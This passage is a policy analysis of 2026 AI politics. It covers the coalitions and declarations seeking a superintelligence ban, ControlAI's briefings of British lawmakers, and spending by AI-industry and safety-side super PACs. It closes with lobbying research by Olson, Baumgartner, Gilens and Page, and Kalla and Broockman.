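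The draft on the meeting page dealt with this by asking signatories to agree only "with the spirit" of the principles. The institute published *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) on 4 March without that line, but many of the principles are loose enough not to need it. A union that wants a tech tax and a conservative who wants higher wages and no new taxes can both agree that AI's benefits "should be shared broadly". Sunstein also recognised this kind of agreement, in which people accept a general principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases. A few principles are more specific, such as criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm and a ban on legal personhood for AI.

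The declaration's principle on superintelligence repeats the two conditions of the 2025 statement, except that it requires scientific consensus that development "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. Read literally, the newer wording is weaker, because a careless company could still be unsafe in developing something that can be developed safely. Another principle is stricter. It rules out systems designed so that they can improve themselves autonomously, which could cover AI well short of superintelligence, and it has no condition for lifting the rule.

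By late 2026 the declaration had 908 individual and 313 organisational signatories. The organisations include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the consumer group Public Citizen. Mustafa Suleyman, who announced a superintelligence team at Microsoft in November 2025, also signed. He has said he wants a superintelligence that stays under human control, so he may regard his own project as the safe kind. Still, if the head of such a team can sign, the principle does not commit its signatories to much.

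The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was the most careful signatory. It attached its own statement, in which it supports "the spirit" of the principles, affirms the five headings, and adds eight demands about work, from collective bargaining to copyright. The statement does not mention superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute first told reporters that the AFL-CIO itself had signed, and Nguyen's article carries a correction that the Tech Institute is a separate body.

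### ControlAI's briefings and the step to a statute

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence, has tried to win over legislators one at a time. Between September 2024 and February 2026 one member of its staff held more than 150 meetings with British legislators and their aides, as she recounts in García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She explains the risk in private and then asks the legislator to support a short public text, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. It has three parts:

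- Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
- Specialised AI brings growth and better public services, but superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security.
- The British government should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

This text gives the reason and leaves out the ban, which is almost the reverse of the 2025 statement. When García Martínez showed it to MPs and staffers, they told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction", but she kept the word. She also makes the same case to every party, because supporters can then repeat it to each other. The Future of Life Institute instead lets each camp bring its own reasons.

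The first ten or so supporters were the hardest to get because they could not point to colleagues who had already signed. Numbers then rose steadily with each round of briefings until 40 or 50 legislators had signed, after which the work became easier because supporters began to introduce their colleagues. lgonza's post *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* puts the total at 125 by 5 May 2026, with 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians who had not signed before a meeting did so afterwards. Two members of a group that works with ControlAI wrote the post, and much of their data came from ControlAI's staff, but the supporters' names are public and anyone can check them. An August 2026 version of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* gives the latest count as "over 125" in Britain and more than 30 in Canada.

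Those 125 legislators endorsed binding regulation, not a ban. ControlAI asked them to support a ban in September 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that the group had drafted. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. Seventy is roughly three quarters of the 93 Westminster supporters of regulation. The two lists need not contain the same people, but the comparison suggests that ControlAI lost less support than one might expect by moving from regulation to a ban. However, signing was fairly safe because private members' bills very rarely become law, and the government said that this one was not the right approach.

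A bill has to settle questions that a statement can leave open. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* describes Sobel's definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage British security because they can evade or overpower the human authorities. Because this defines superintelligence by its danger rather than by comparison with human ability, nobody has to decide how many tasks count as "essentially all", but somebody has to judge what an unfinished system would be capable of. The definition also puts one group's reason for a ban, national security, back into the text. An AI that took most people's jobs but could not threaten the state might be perfectly legal, which would suit a national-security official better than a union. The bill also creates criminal offences, provides for monitoring of precursor technologies and obliges the government to seek a global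 ban, and a supporter of the general aim could object to any of these.

García Martínez makes the same point about policy in general: "Each additional design choice opens a new axis of disagreement." She advises deciding early which parts of a proposal are essential and conceding the rest. That is harder for a cross-ideological coalition than for a single campaign group, because the coalition's members may not agree on which parts are essential.

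Support from many legislators also does not amount to support from a government. By lgonza's count, ministers held at least 530 documented meetings about AI with the AI industry between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. The comparison is not quite fair, because ControlAI was mostly courting backbenchers, but backbenchers do not decide what the government supports.

### From signatures to an organisation

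On 15 September 2026, a week after Sobel introduced his bill in London, the Future of Life Institute held the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. According to NPR, the all-day event was meant to persuade Congress to move faster on AI. Curi reported that some speakers also hoped to make AI an issue in the midterm elections. Besides the union leaders, clergy and parents, the programme included Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee; Greg Casar, the co-author of Sanders's bill; Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic; the actor Ashley Judd; and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had lost a congressional primary centred on AI safety.

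Bannon spoke straight after Sanders. Both attacked the power of technology companies, but they gave opposite advice about China. Sanders also challenged AI executives to stop financing super PACs. Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, found that speakers largely agreed that stronger safeguards were needed, but not necessarily on which ones. An event can accommodate such disagreement more easily than a shared text can, because each speaker answers only for their own speech.

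Running an organisation together is harder than signing the same text. In March 2026 Humans First met in a New York church hall to unite left and right against the AI companies. One of its organisers was Jeremy Ornstein, who had risen to prominence in the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement, and Joe Allen from Bannon's show took part. Exactly a month later it relaunched as a body of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer said the joint version had been a great idea in theory, but left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways. In May the new Humans First published a letter from more than 60 Trump loyalists asking him to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release, which is a demand for licensing rather than a ban.

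The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Aguirre co-founded it with Project Liberty founder Frank McCourt and others. Its five areas of work include coordinating policy, designing safer AI systems and cooperating with countries other than the United States and China. None explicitly includes a prohibition on superintelligence.

### Who pays

The Future of Life Institute's audited *Financial Statements* show that it spent $46.2 million in 2025. It gave more than half of that, $26.7 million, to other charities in grants, and spent $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5.0 million on payroll. The accounts do not name the grant recipients, so they do not show how many of the declaration's signatories receive the institute's money.

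A single donor supplied 99% of the institute's revenue, and the notes record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit whose board includes the institute's executive director. At the end of the year the institute held $2.9 million in cash, enough for about three weeks of spending at the 2025 rate, so it depends on further transfers. Future of Life Institute's *Finances* traces the wealth to Vitalik Buterin, "our largest donor by far", and says that part of his 2021 gift serves as an endowment. Lightcone probably holds that endowment, which would explain the accounts, though neither document says so. The institute also says that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or companies trying to build artificial general intelligence.

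The institute budgeted up to $8 million for Protect What's Human, a 2026 advertising campaign aimed at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, as AFP reported in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). The campaign could cost more than all of the institute's marketing in 2025. Because the institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, it can tell voters that AI is dangerous but cannot support or oppose candidates.

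The coalition would find the institute hard to replace, because it ran the 2025 statement, hosted the New Orleans meeting, commissioned the polling on the declaration and organised the Assembly. The unions and churches have money and members, and would continue their own campaigns if the institute closed, but it is less clear who would keep bringing them together.

### The charge that donors invented the coalition

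Some of Trump's allies suspect that groups like Humans First are "astroturf", campaigns made to look grassroots to hide their wealthy backers. They have some evidence. Humans First grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its money and has spent heavily on AI safety. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the movement's total political and charitable spending at $5.9 billion over six years and accused it of hiring Republican lobbyists as cover. Jordan Schachtel, a conservative publisher, likened this to putting a product in a new wrapper.

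Kremer told the Washington Examiner that Moskovitz had given the center nothing for several years, that Humans First had separated from it before she joined, and that her group had taken no money from him. If that is right, he is not paying for her work now, though the organisation still came out of the center. Many conservative parents share her reasons, which include stories of chatbots manipulating children, independently of any donor.

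The same charge is harder to make against the Future of Life Institute, because its main benefactor, Vitalik Buterin, dislikes what it has become. He said in 2026 that he was no longer closely aligned with the institute, which had moved from a broad agenda on existential risks to cultural and political advocacy around AI, according to BingX's *Vitalik Buterin clarifies split with Future of Life Institute*. He had expected it to raise between $10 million and $25 million from his gift of cryptocurrency, but it raised about $500 million. If he were directing the coalition, he would be unlikely to complain about its direction. Yet the gift was unconditional, so the institute doesn't have to answer to him. It doesn't answer to the unions and churches that sign its texts either, and its five-person board decides what it stands for.

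The members' grievances are clearly their own, not a donor's invention. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", and that she wanted allies because lawmakers could resist teachers alone more easily than teachers, churches and conservatives together. The charge of donor invention is more plausible for the one demand that the institute contributed, a prohibition on superintelligence. The teachers' union left superintelligence out of its own resolution on AI, which it passed four months after the declaration appeared.

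## How AI money reaches elections and lawmakers

People who want light regulation of AI have four main ways to spend money on politics. They can fund super PACs, give to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors, hire registered lobbyists, or give to committees close to the president. Supporters of stricter rules use most of the same routes. The routes differ in how much the public can see and what a donor can hope to get.

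### Super PACs

Leading the Future collects large gifts and passes much of the money to two arms, one for each party. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026), a tracker built from FEC filings, lists the gifts through March 2026. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had each given $25 million. OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million. By then Leading the Future had moved $10 million each to Think Big, which spends in Democratic contests, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. It sent each another $10 million in the next three months, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

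The two arms then buy advertisements. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. In Utah, Think Big praised the Democrat Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, American Mission supported the Republican Chris Gober, whom an advertisement called a "MAGA warrior". Neither slogan is about AI. The network doesn't need voters to agree with it about AI if the candidates know who helped them.

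*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the method to Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake built up an enormous fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry opposed, and rewarded friendly candidates in both parties. Leading the Future shares a strategist with Fairshake, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

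Spending against a candidate works mainly as a threat to other lawmakers. Leading the Future's network spent $8.2 million opposing candidates, all of it against Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature. A legislator considering a similar bill in another state can't know whether the network will spend $8 million against them at the next election, and may drop the bill before it spends anything. The threat works only while lawmakers believe that the money wins elections. The spending can also give its target free publicity. Bores told The Intercept that it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

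Super PACs must report their donors and the candidates they spend on, but the reports can be incomplete. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics watchdog, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission had each sent more than 90% of their spending to two Delaware corporations. Both corporations were formed on the same day and listed mail centres as their addresses, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). This arrangement hides the firms that make and place the advertisements. If one of those firms also worked for the candidate, it could share the campaign's plans with the super PAC, and the spending would be less independent than the law requires. The complaint is an allegation and does not show that any firm did this.

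The other gap is that donors may be disclosed only after the vote. Building the Future, a late addition to the network, began advertising in mid-October and spent $2.51 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Almost three weeks after the election, Citation Needed still listed no reported donors for Building the Future. Super PACs had until 3 December to file their post-election reports, well after South Carolina had voted. Voters could have guessed that the money came from the network's usual backers, but they had no filing to confirm it.

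### Backing candidates who would win anyway

Leading the Future's network spent in 50 races. Excluding the Bores and Graham races, it spent an average of about half a million dollars per race, and many of the recipients were almost certain to win. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* gives two examples from the primaries. American Mission spent $747,550 on Gober and $511,025 on Steinmann, both Republicans. Both won more than half of the vote, the threshold for avoiding a run-off under state rules.

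White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which rewards loyal politicians and produces an impressive success rate. A Fairshake spokesman claimed that the crypto network had backed winners in 86 of 93 races (about 92%). White sorted the races by competitiveness and found that Fairshake won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were close. Most of the wins therefore came in races that the industry did not affect, though a lawmaker who hears the 92% figure may conclude that the industry decides elections.

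AI money followed a similar pattern in the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), he suggested that a few members of Congress who can stop regulation may be as useful as members who can pass laws. A member in a safe seat can also stay for decades and rise to chair a committee. Spending half a million dollars may therefore make sense for a network that mostly wants to block rules, even if the money doesn't change any election result.

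Donors have less leverage over politicians in safe seats, who don't need their help. A politician who would have won by 20 points anyway can thank the donor, take the next call, and still vote the other way when constituents are angry about a data centre. The donor's goodwill is probably most useful on technical questions that few voters follow.

### Nonprofits that need not name their donors

Leading the Future also launched a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, in October 2025 to advertise for federal rather than state regulation. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted that the group does not have to disclose its donors. Such a nonprofit can praise or criticise a named candidate's record on AI. If it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", its only reporting requirement is to tell the tax authorities its total income once a year,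 according to NOTUS.

This may explain why the network claims more money than its filings show. Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to a news article that Rep. Lieu's office republished. Leading the Future's *FEC Form 3X* (2026) shows receipts of $50.3 million for the same period. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the group was claiming more than $140 million together with its affiliates. Its main committee had reported about $75.5 million by then. The difference of $60 million or so could be unpaid pledges, money in the nonprofit, or both. The launch figure of more than $100 million should likewise count as an announcement, not as money received.

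The main group on the safety side is a nonprofit, Public First Action, which said at the end of June 2026 that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in ten days (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). It passes money to two super PACs, Jobs and Democracy for Democrats and Defending Our Values for Republicans. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) shows that the first had raised $20.7 million by the end of September, including $15.4 million from Public First Action. Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) puts the second's total at $8.4 million, including $7.9 million from the nonprofit. The FEC reports therefore list the nonprofit as the source of about 80% of the two PACs' money but do not show who gave to the nonprofit.

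The industry side is more open about its donors. Public records show that Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave $75 million, or 93%, of the $80.8 million that Leading the Future's super PACs raised. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* pointed out that Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, even though it lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue.

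Anthropic is the largest known donor. Gage puts its gifts to Public First Action at $40 million. Older counts of $20 million leave out a second $20 million gift, made after June. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes Anthropic as the network's chief funder, but if the nonprofit had raised $80 million before the second gift, Anthropic's share is at most about 40%. Most of the other donors are unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the super PACs $1 million, and several of the company's researchers gave between $250,000 and $1 million.

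Anthropic stipulated that Public First Action could not spend the company's money on elections, according to Sledge. If the group kept to that condition, unnamed donors paid for most of the $15 million campaign supporting Bores. The condition probably matters less than it seems, because $40 million for educating the public lets the group spend other gifts on campaigning.

### Lobbyists

Super PACs are active around elections, whereas lobbyists are in Washington while Congress writes bills. Federal law requires lobbyists to register and to report each quarter how much a client paid, which issues they worked on and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They do not have to name the members they met or describe what they asked for. The reports also do not break down a company's spending by issue, so if a company lobbies on tax and trade as well as AI, readers cannot tell exactly how much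 it spent on AI.

The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counted 307 lobbyists working for a group of large technology companies, including OpenAI, in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Many of them probably spent little time on AI, but the count gives an idea of how many people the industry can call on when a committee is changing a bill's definitions.

Companies pay lobbyists to meet with lawmakers and often to supply their staff with facts and draft wording. This costs much less than funding a Senate race and attracts less attention. It may also be more useful to the industry, since an exemption in a bill can save a company more money than a friendly new member could. But lobbyists cannot promise votes, and they do best on obscure subjects. AI has become less obscure as voters have become angrier about it. A super PAC can strengthen a lobbyist's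 position even if neither the lobbyist nor the lawmaker mentions it, because the lawmaker already knows which companies have large funds.

### The White House

Giving to the president's committees is the most direct way for AI money to reach a decision-maker. According to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Trump dropped the customary limits on donations for his 2025 inauguration, and AI companies were among the businesses that gave millions. In September 2025 the Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC, according to the Brennan Center. They gave the same amount to Leading the Future. MAGA Inc.'s *FEC Form 3X* (2026), the post-election report filed on 3 December, shows that the super PAC began 2026 with $304.4 million, spent $471.2 million during the year and had $3.5 million left.

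Public filings name the donors to such committees but generally don't show what those donors later discuss with officials. Critics still think the donors get results. Johnston (2026) noted in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* that former partners of the firm took important government posts and that the firm successfully pushed for the executive order against state AI laws. According to Fortune (2025), Leading the Future set out to align with David Sacks at the White House.

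The Campaign Legal Center says these gifts brought clear "returns". The timing is consistent with that but does not prove that the money changed anything. Rivalry with China already gave Trump a reason to want light regulation, and donors often give to politicians who agree with them. The gifts may have bought faster action and attention more than a change of mind. An executive order is weaker than a statute, because courts can strike it down and the next president can withdraw it.

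### Meta, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together

Meta prefers to run its own committees. The Reform Compass found more than $65 million in at least four of them, several of which Meta never announced. Almost all of that money was still unspent in June 2026. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an anonymous tracker, listed $45 million in the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million in a California committee, neither of which had been active, and only $1.9 million in spending. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on Texas primaries for state offices, including the legislature, which counts that cover only Congress leave out. Meta has data centres in Texas, and state politicians decide many of the rules for them.

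Gage's AI populists have two super PACs, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together. Guardrails Alliance launched in June 2026 with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Karthik Ganapathy and Rob Flaherty, who both worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups concentrate on attacking candidates, so they use the same threat as Leading the Future, but against politicians who receive the AI industry's help. If a donation from the industry reliably brings hostile advertising, some politicians will prefer not to receive it.

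### Why the published totals differ

Published totals for AI's political money in this election cycle range from under $40 million to more than $230 million, mostly because they count different things. Some include cryptocurrency, and some measure money raised instead of money spent. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) uses White's tracker to cover only AI super PACs, and Tech Oversight's *Election 2026* (2026) draws on tax filings as well as FEC data.

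| Count | Amount | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Gage, to 6 November | $72.3 million spent | AI-focused super PACs: $27.9 million on the industry side, $44.4 million from safety and populist groups |
| Stan, 5 November | $79 million spent | AI super PACs on all sides, in 68 House and Senate seats |
| White, 13 November | $250 million spent | AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together; about $170 million is cryptocurrency |
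| Citation Needed, 22 November | $37.3 million spent | Leading the Future's network only |
| The Intercept, via Bot Mutiny, 29 October | More than $30 million paid | Leading the Future's payments through Delaware corporations |
| Campaign Legal Center, 29 September | More than $180 million given | Gifts by AI companies and wealthy individuals to super PACs and nonprofits, including Anthropic's |
| Tech Oversight, 12 June | More than $237 million raised | 17 committees, many of which had spent little |

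Leading the Future's spending total already includes the Delaware payments. The network had spent roughly $35 million on candidates by late October. The complaint to the FEC puts the Delaware share at 90%, which would be a little over $31 million.

The two figures for the industry side are harder to reconcile. Gage's $27.9 million is almost $10 million below Citation Needed's $37.3 million, and the 16 days between them cannot explain the difference, because nearly all campaign spending ends on election day. The higher figure is more likely to be right. Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million on primaries by the end of June, according to the article from Lieu's office, and Stan reports about $10 million for the general election, which together exceed Gage's total. Late filings may explain part of the gap, since Gage lists $3.2 million in support of Graham and Citation Needed lists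 $5.2 million.

With the higher figure, total AI spending comes to about $82 million, close to Stan's $79 million and to White's $250 million after cryptocurrency is excluded. The safety and populist groups still spent more than the industry side, but the ratio falls from 1.6 to 1.2. Public First's two arms account for $26.4 million of the safety and populist groups' spending. The remaining $18 million or so came from Guardrails Alliance, Tomorrow Together and smaller allies, including a New York group funded by staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and the trading firm Jane Street.

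These sums are small by the standards of American elections. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026) counted $3.2 billion of outside money in decided general-election races for Congress and another $777 million in primaries. AI's share was about 2%.

### A divided industry

The AI industry's political spending does not reflect a single position. OpenAI's president is one of Leading the Future's largest donors, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, was among the company heads who backed a slowdown in September 2026. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Meta's committees hold $65 million, while Todor Markov, an employee of its superintelligence laboratory, gave $50,000 to each of Public First's party arms.

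Amodei went further than the September call in a November 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit, for example by asking for rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic is worth close to $1 trillion and could pay for testing that might bankrupt a start-up. But it also applies to Leading the Future's donors, who want a single, light set of federal rules in place of state laws, which would suit the companies they have invested in.

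Amodei opposes even a general pause, so a candidate could accept help from the network Anthropic funds and still vote against a prohibition on superintelligence.

### How much more the industry could spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $740 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres and equipment, according to figures Fortune published in October. Leading the Future's launch figure of $100 million is about 0.014% of that total. All the outside money that PaidForPolitics counted in congressional races is about 0.5% of it.

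The comparison shows what the companies could afford, but it is little evidence of what they intend to do. Of the four, only Meta is known to have put tens of millions of dollars into AI committees. Leading the Future depends on money from two venture capitalists and one couple. Money for data centres comes from shareholders and lenders who expect a return, so a board would find it hard to justify moving billions of dollars into elections. Still, a company could rationally spend a great deal to stop a law that it expects to delay a $100 billion project by a few months. If Congress came close to passing a ban, the sums from 2026 would be a poor guide to what the industry would spend.

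Leading the Future finished the 2026 cycle with just over $20 million unspent, and Meta's largest committees had barely started spending, so lack of money did not hold the industry back. Public anger seems more likely to have done so. Sledge's sources thought the super PACs had avoided contested races because they realised how much voters disliked AI, and a bigger budget would not have solved that problem. The industry could put more money into lobbying, which voters notice less, or keep a large reserve that lawmakers know about. Leading the Future says it will be back in 2028.

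## What research on lobbying says about mixed coalitions and money

Two venture capitalists and one couple gave almost all the money that Leading the Future's super PACs raised. Most of the Americans who tell pollsters they oppose superintelligence have presumably never given money to stop it. The economist Mancur Olson explained this kind of imbalance in the 1960s, and political scientists have since measured how often it determines what governments do.

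### Why five companies organise more easily than 100 million households

People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they agree on what they want. Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that this follows from self-interest. If a tariff raises the price of a crop, every farmer who grows it gains, including those who paid nothing to the lobby that won the tariff. One farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes, so a farmer who cares only about his own income keeps his money. If every farmer reasons this way, the lobby never forms.

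A example with invented numbers shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that five firms would each lose $50 billion from a ban on superintelligence, and that 100 million households each value the ban at $500. The firms' total stake of $250 billion is only five times the households' $50 billion, but each firm's stake is 100 million times each household's. Suppose also that either side can shift the chance of a ban by a tenth of a percentage point with a $10 million campaign. That shift is worth $50 million to a single firm, so any one of the five would profit from paying for the whole campaign. It is also worth $50 million to the households together, but a household that gave $20 would raise the chance of a ban by two in a billion, which is worth about a ten-thousandth of a cent to it.

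The firms have a milder version of the same problem, since four of them benefit when the fifth pays. In his dictionary entry *Collective Action* (2008), Olson called the usual result the "exploitation of the great by the small", in which whoever has the most at stake pays the most and the rest contribute little. Both sides of AI politics look like this, since Leading the Future and the Future of Life Institute each depend on a few very large donors.

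Large groups can organise if they offer members something that non-members do not get. Unions have made membership a condition of employment, and professional associations sell insurance and journals. Their political power is then a by-product of an organisation that people joined for other reasons. Similarly, people come to church to worship, and the church already has a mailing list and a building when a political question arises. But the organisation has to keep serving the purpose its members joined for. A union that spent heavily on superintelligence while its members lost a wage dispute would soon lose members.

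Single donors avoid the problem of numbers, but their motives fit Olson's theory less well. He admitted that it explained little about philanthropic and religious lobbies, and that someone who expects an infinite benefit, such as a utopia, might rationally contribute even to a very large group. Fear of extinction seems to be the reverse case, but fear for oneself is not enough to justify a gift. A household that valued the ban at $10 million, because it expected to die otherwise, would gain only two cents from its $20 gift. The gift makes sense for a donor who also counts the lives of strangers, because the benefit across all 100 million households is about $2 million. This may be why so much of the money for preventing superintelligence comes from people who give on altruistic principle.

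Olson also thought that voting and signing petitions take so little effort that people do them without considering what they will get in return. His theory therefore allows for a coalition that attracts many signatures and votes but few small donations.

He also thought that business can lose. An industry wins a tariff or a tax loophole because nobody else has organised to stop it. On questions that divide the whole country, business faces unions and other large groups, and business as a whole had failed to prevent progressive taxation and social-welfare laws. An obscure exemption in an AI bill resembles a tax loophole, but a ban on superintelligence would be a public fight of the kind that business sometimes loses.

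### How often the richer side wins

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, tried to measure the effect of money without picking famous cases. They sampled organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving more weight to the most active, and asked a lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue to reach them. The resulting 98 issues ranged from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years. They sorted the participants into 214 sides, counting everyone who wanted the same outcome as one side whether or not they worked together.

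The side that spent more on lobbying got its way on 52% of the 64 issues where the researchers could make the comparison, and the side that gave more in campaign contributions got its way on 47%. Neither figure is statistically different from 50%. According to the synopsis of *Lobbying and Policy Change* on Baumgartner's website, resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

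Defending existing policy was a much better predictor of success. Policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, or on 58 after four. Only 19 issues had a large gap in resources. The richer side won six of the seven times it defended existing policy. It got at least some change in five of the twelve cases where it wanted change, or 42%, which is about the same as the 41% of all issues on which policy changed. These are small numbers, but they suggest that money helps more with blocking change than with enacting it.

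The researchers also estimated how each side's chances after two years would move if one factor changed and the others stayed at typical values:

| Change in circumstances | Chance that defenders keep existing policy | Chance that challengers win some change |
|---|---|---|
| A side's resources relative to its opponents' rise from the 20th to the 80th percentile | 76% to 94% | 17% to 32% |
| The president's administration joins the opposing side | 88% to 29% | 24% to 6% |

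Money helps in these estimates, though its effect weakens after four years. The administration's position matters more, and in one case it made up for a lack of money. AIDS activists wanted the United States to let manufacturers produce generic drugs for Africa without paying the patent holders. ACT UP, one of the groups on their side, had no lobbyists, made no campaign contributions and said it had no paid staff. The drug companies had one of the best-funded trade associations in Washington, and Congress dropped the provision. Bill Clinton then introduced it by executive order.

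Politicians may still respond to money even though it only weakly predicts which side wins. Baumgartner and colleagues found that rich and poor groups often lobbied on the same side, and since allies win or lose together, differences in their wealth cannot predict who wins. Well-funded campaigns also tend to provoke well-funded opponents. Money may have its greatest effect in ways that a count of victories leaves out, such as keeping an issue off the agenda. One lobbyist described a close ally in Congress who voted as promised but would not press his colleagues, because he hoped to raise money from business, "the high-tech community in particular".

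In the 2026 elections, the safety and populist groups slightly outspent the industry side, which fits the finding that spending by one side draws spending by the other. But that balance would not last in a fight over a ban, because most of the safety side's money comes from funders who do not support one.

In the best-known study of whom American policy serves, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared public preferences with policy outcomes on 1,779 national issues from 1981 to 2002. They concluded that the preferences of the average American had a "minuscule, near-zero, statistically non-significant impact" on policy, as quoted in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Effect of Average American on U.S. Government's Policies*. If they are right, lawmakers can infer very little about what Congress will do from a poll showing that most Americans oppose superintelligence.

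The Equality by Lot blog post *Commentary on Gilens and Page, "Average citizens have no political influence"* (2014) questioned the study's data, calling it surprising that 1,779 of the 1,932 cases showed a clear relationship between preferences and policy when most laws are messy compromises. A simpler limitation is that average and rich citizens often want the same thing, and then average citizens get what they want whether or not they have any influence of their own. An average voter who opposes superintelligence may do better than the study suggests if many rich voters oppose it too.

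The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) tried to reconcile Gilens with Baumgartner by proposing that a small top tier of established interest groups shapes policy, while the total sums on each side cancel out. But Baumgartner's team looked for such a tier. They counted each side's allies on *Fortune* magazine's list of the most powerful lobbies, which included the AFL-CIO and the Chamber of Commerce. The count did not predict success, partly because these groups opposed each other on 17 issues.

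### What a donation buys

Donations can get the donor a meeting even if they rarely change the outcome. Kalla and Broockman ran the first randomised field experiment on this question in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. A political organisation asked 191 congressional offices to meet members of the organisation who lived in their districts and had donated to campaigns. It told a randomly chosen group of offices that the visitors were donors and did not tell the rest. Because the groups were chosen at random, a difference in how they responded can be attributed to whether they were told about the donations.

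Only 2.4% of congressional offices made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available when they did not know the visitors were donors, according to a news report reproduced on Election Law Blog. Offices that did know made a senior person available several times as often. These were ordinary donors whom nobody in the office would have recognised. Kalla and Broockman argued in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network that big donors must find it even easier to get such meetings.

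The experiment does not show why the offices preferred donors. ThinkProgress' *Campaign donations buy politicians according to science* quoted the researchers' caution that officials might want more money, but might also expect donors to be better informed or more likely to vote. Getting a meeting also does not guarantee that the official will vote the way the donor wants.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, looked for the same advantage in local government by sending freedom of information requests to municipalities in five states. They found no evidence that donors got better access. The two results are compatible, because a clerk has a legal duty to answer a records request, while a member of Congress can choose whom to meet. Donations probably matter most when officials have little time and are free to refuse.

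### When it helps to have unlikely allies

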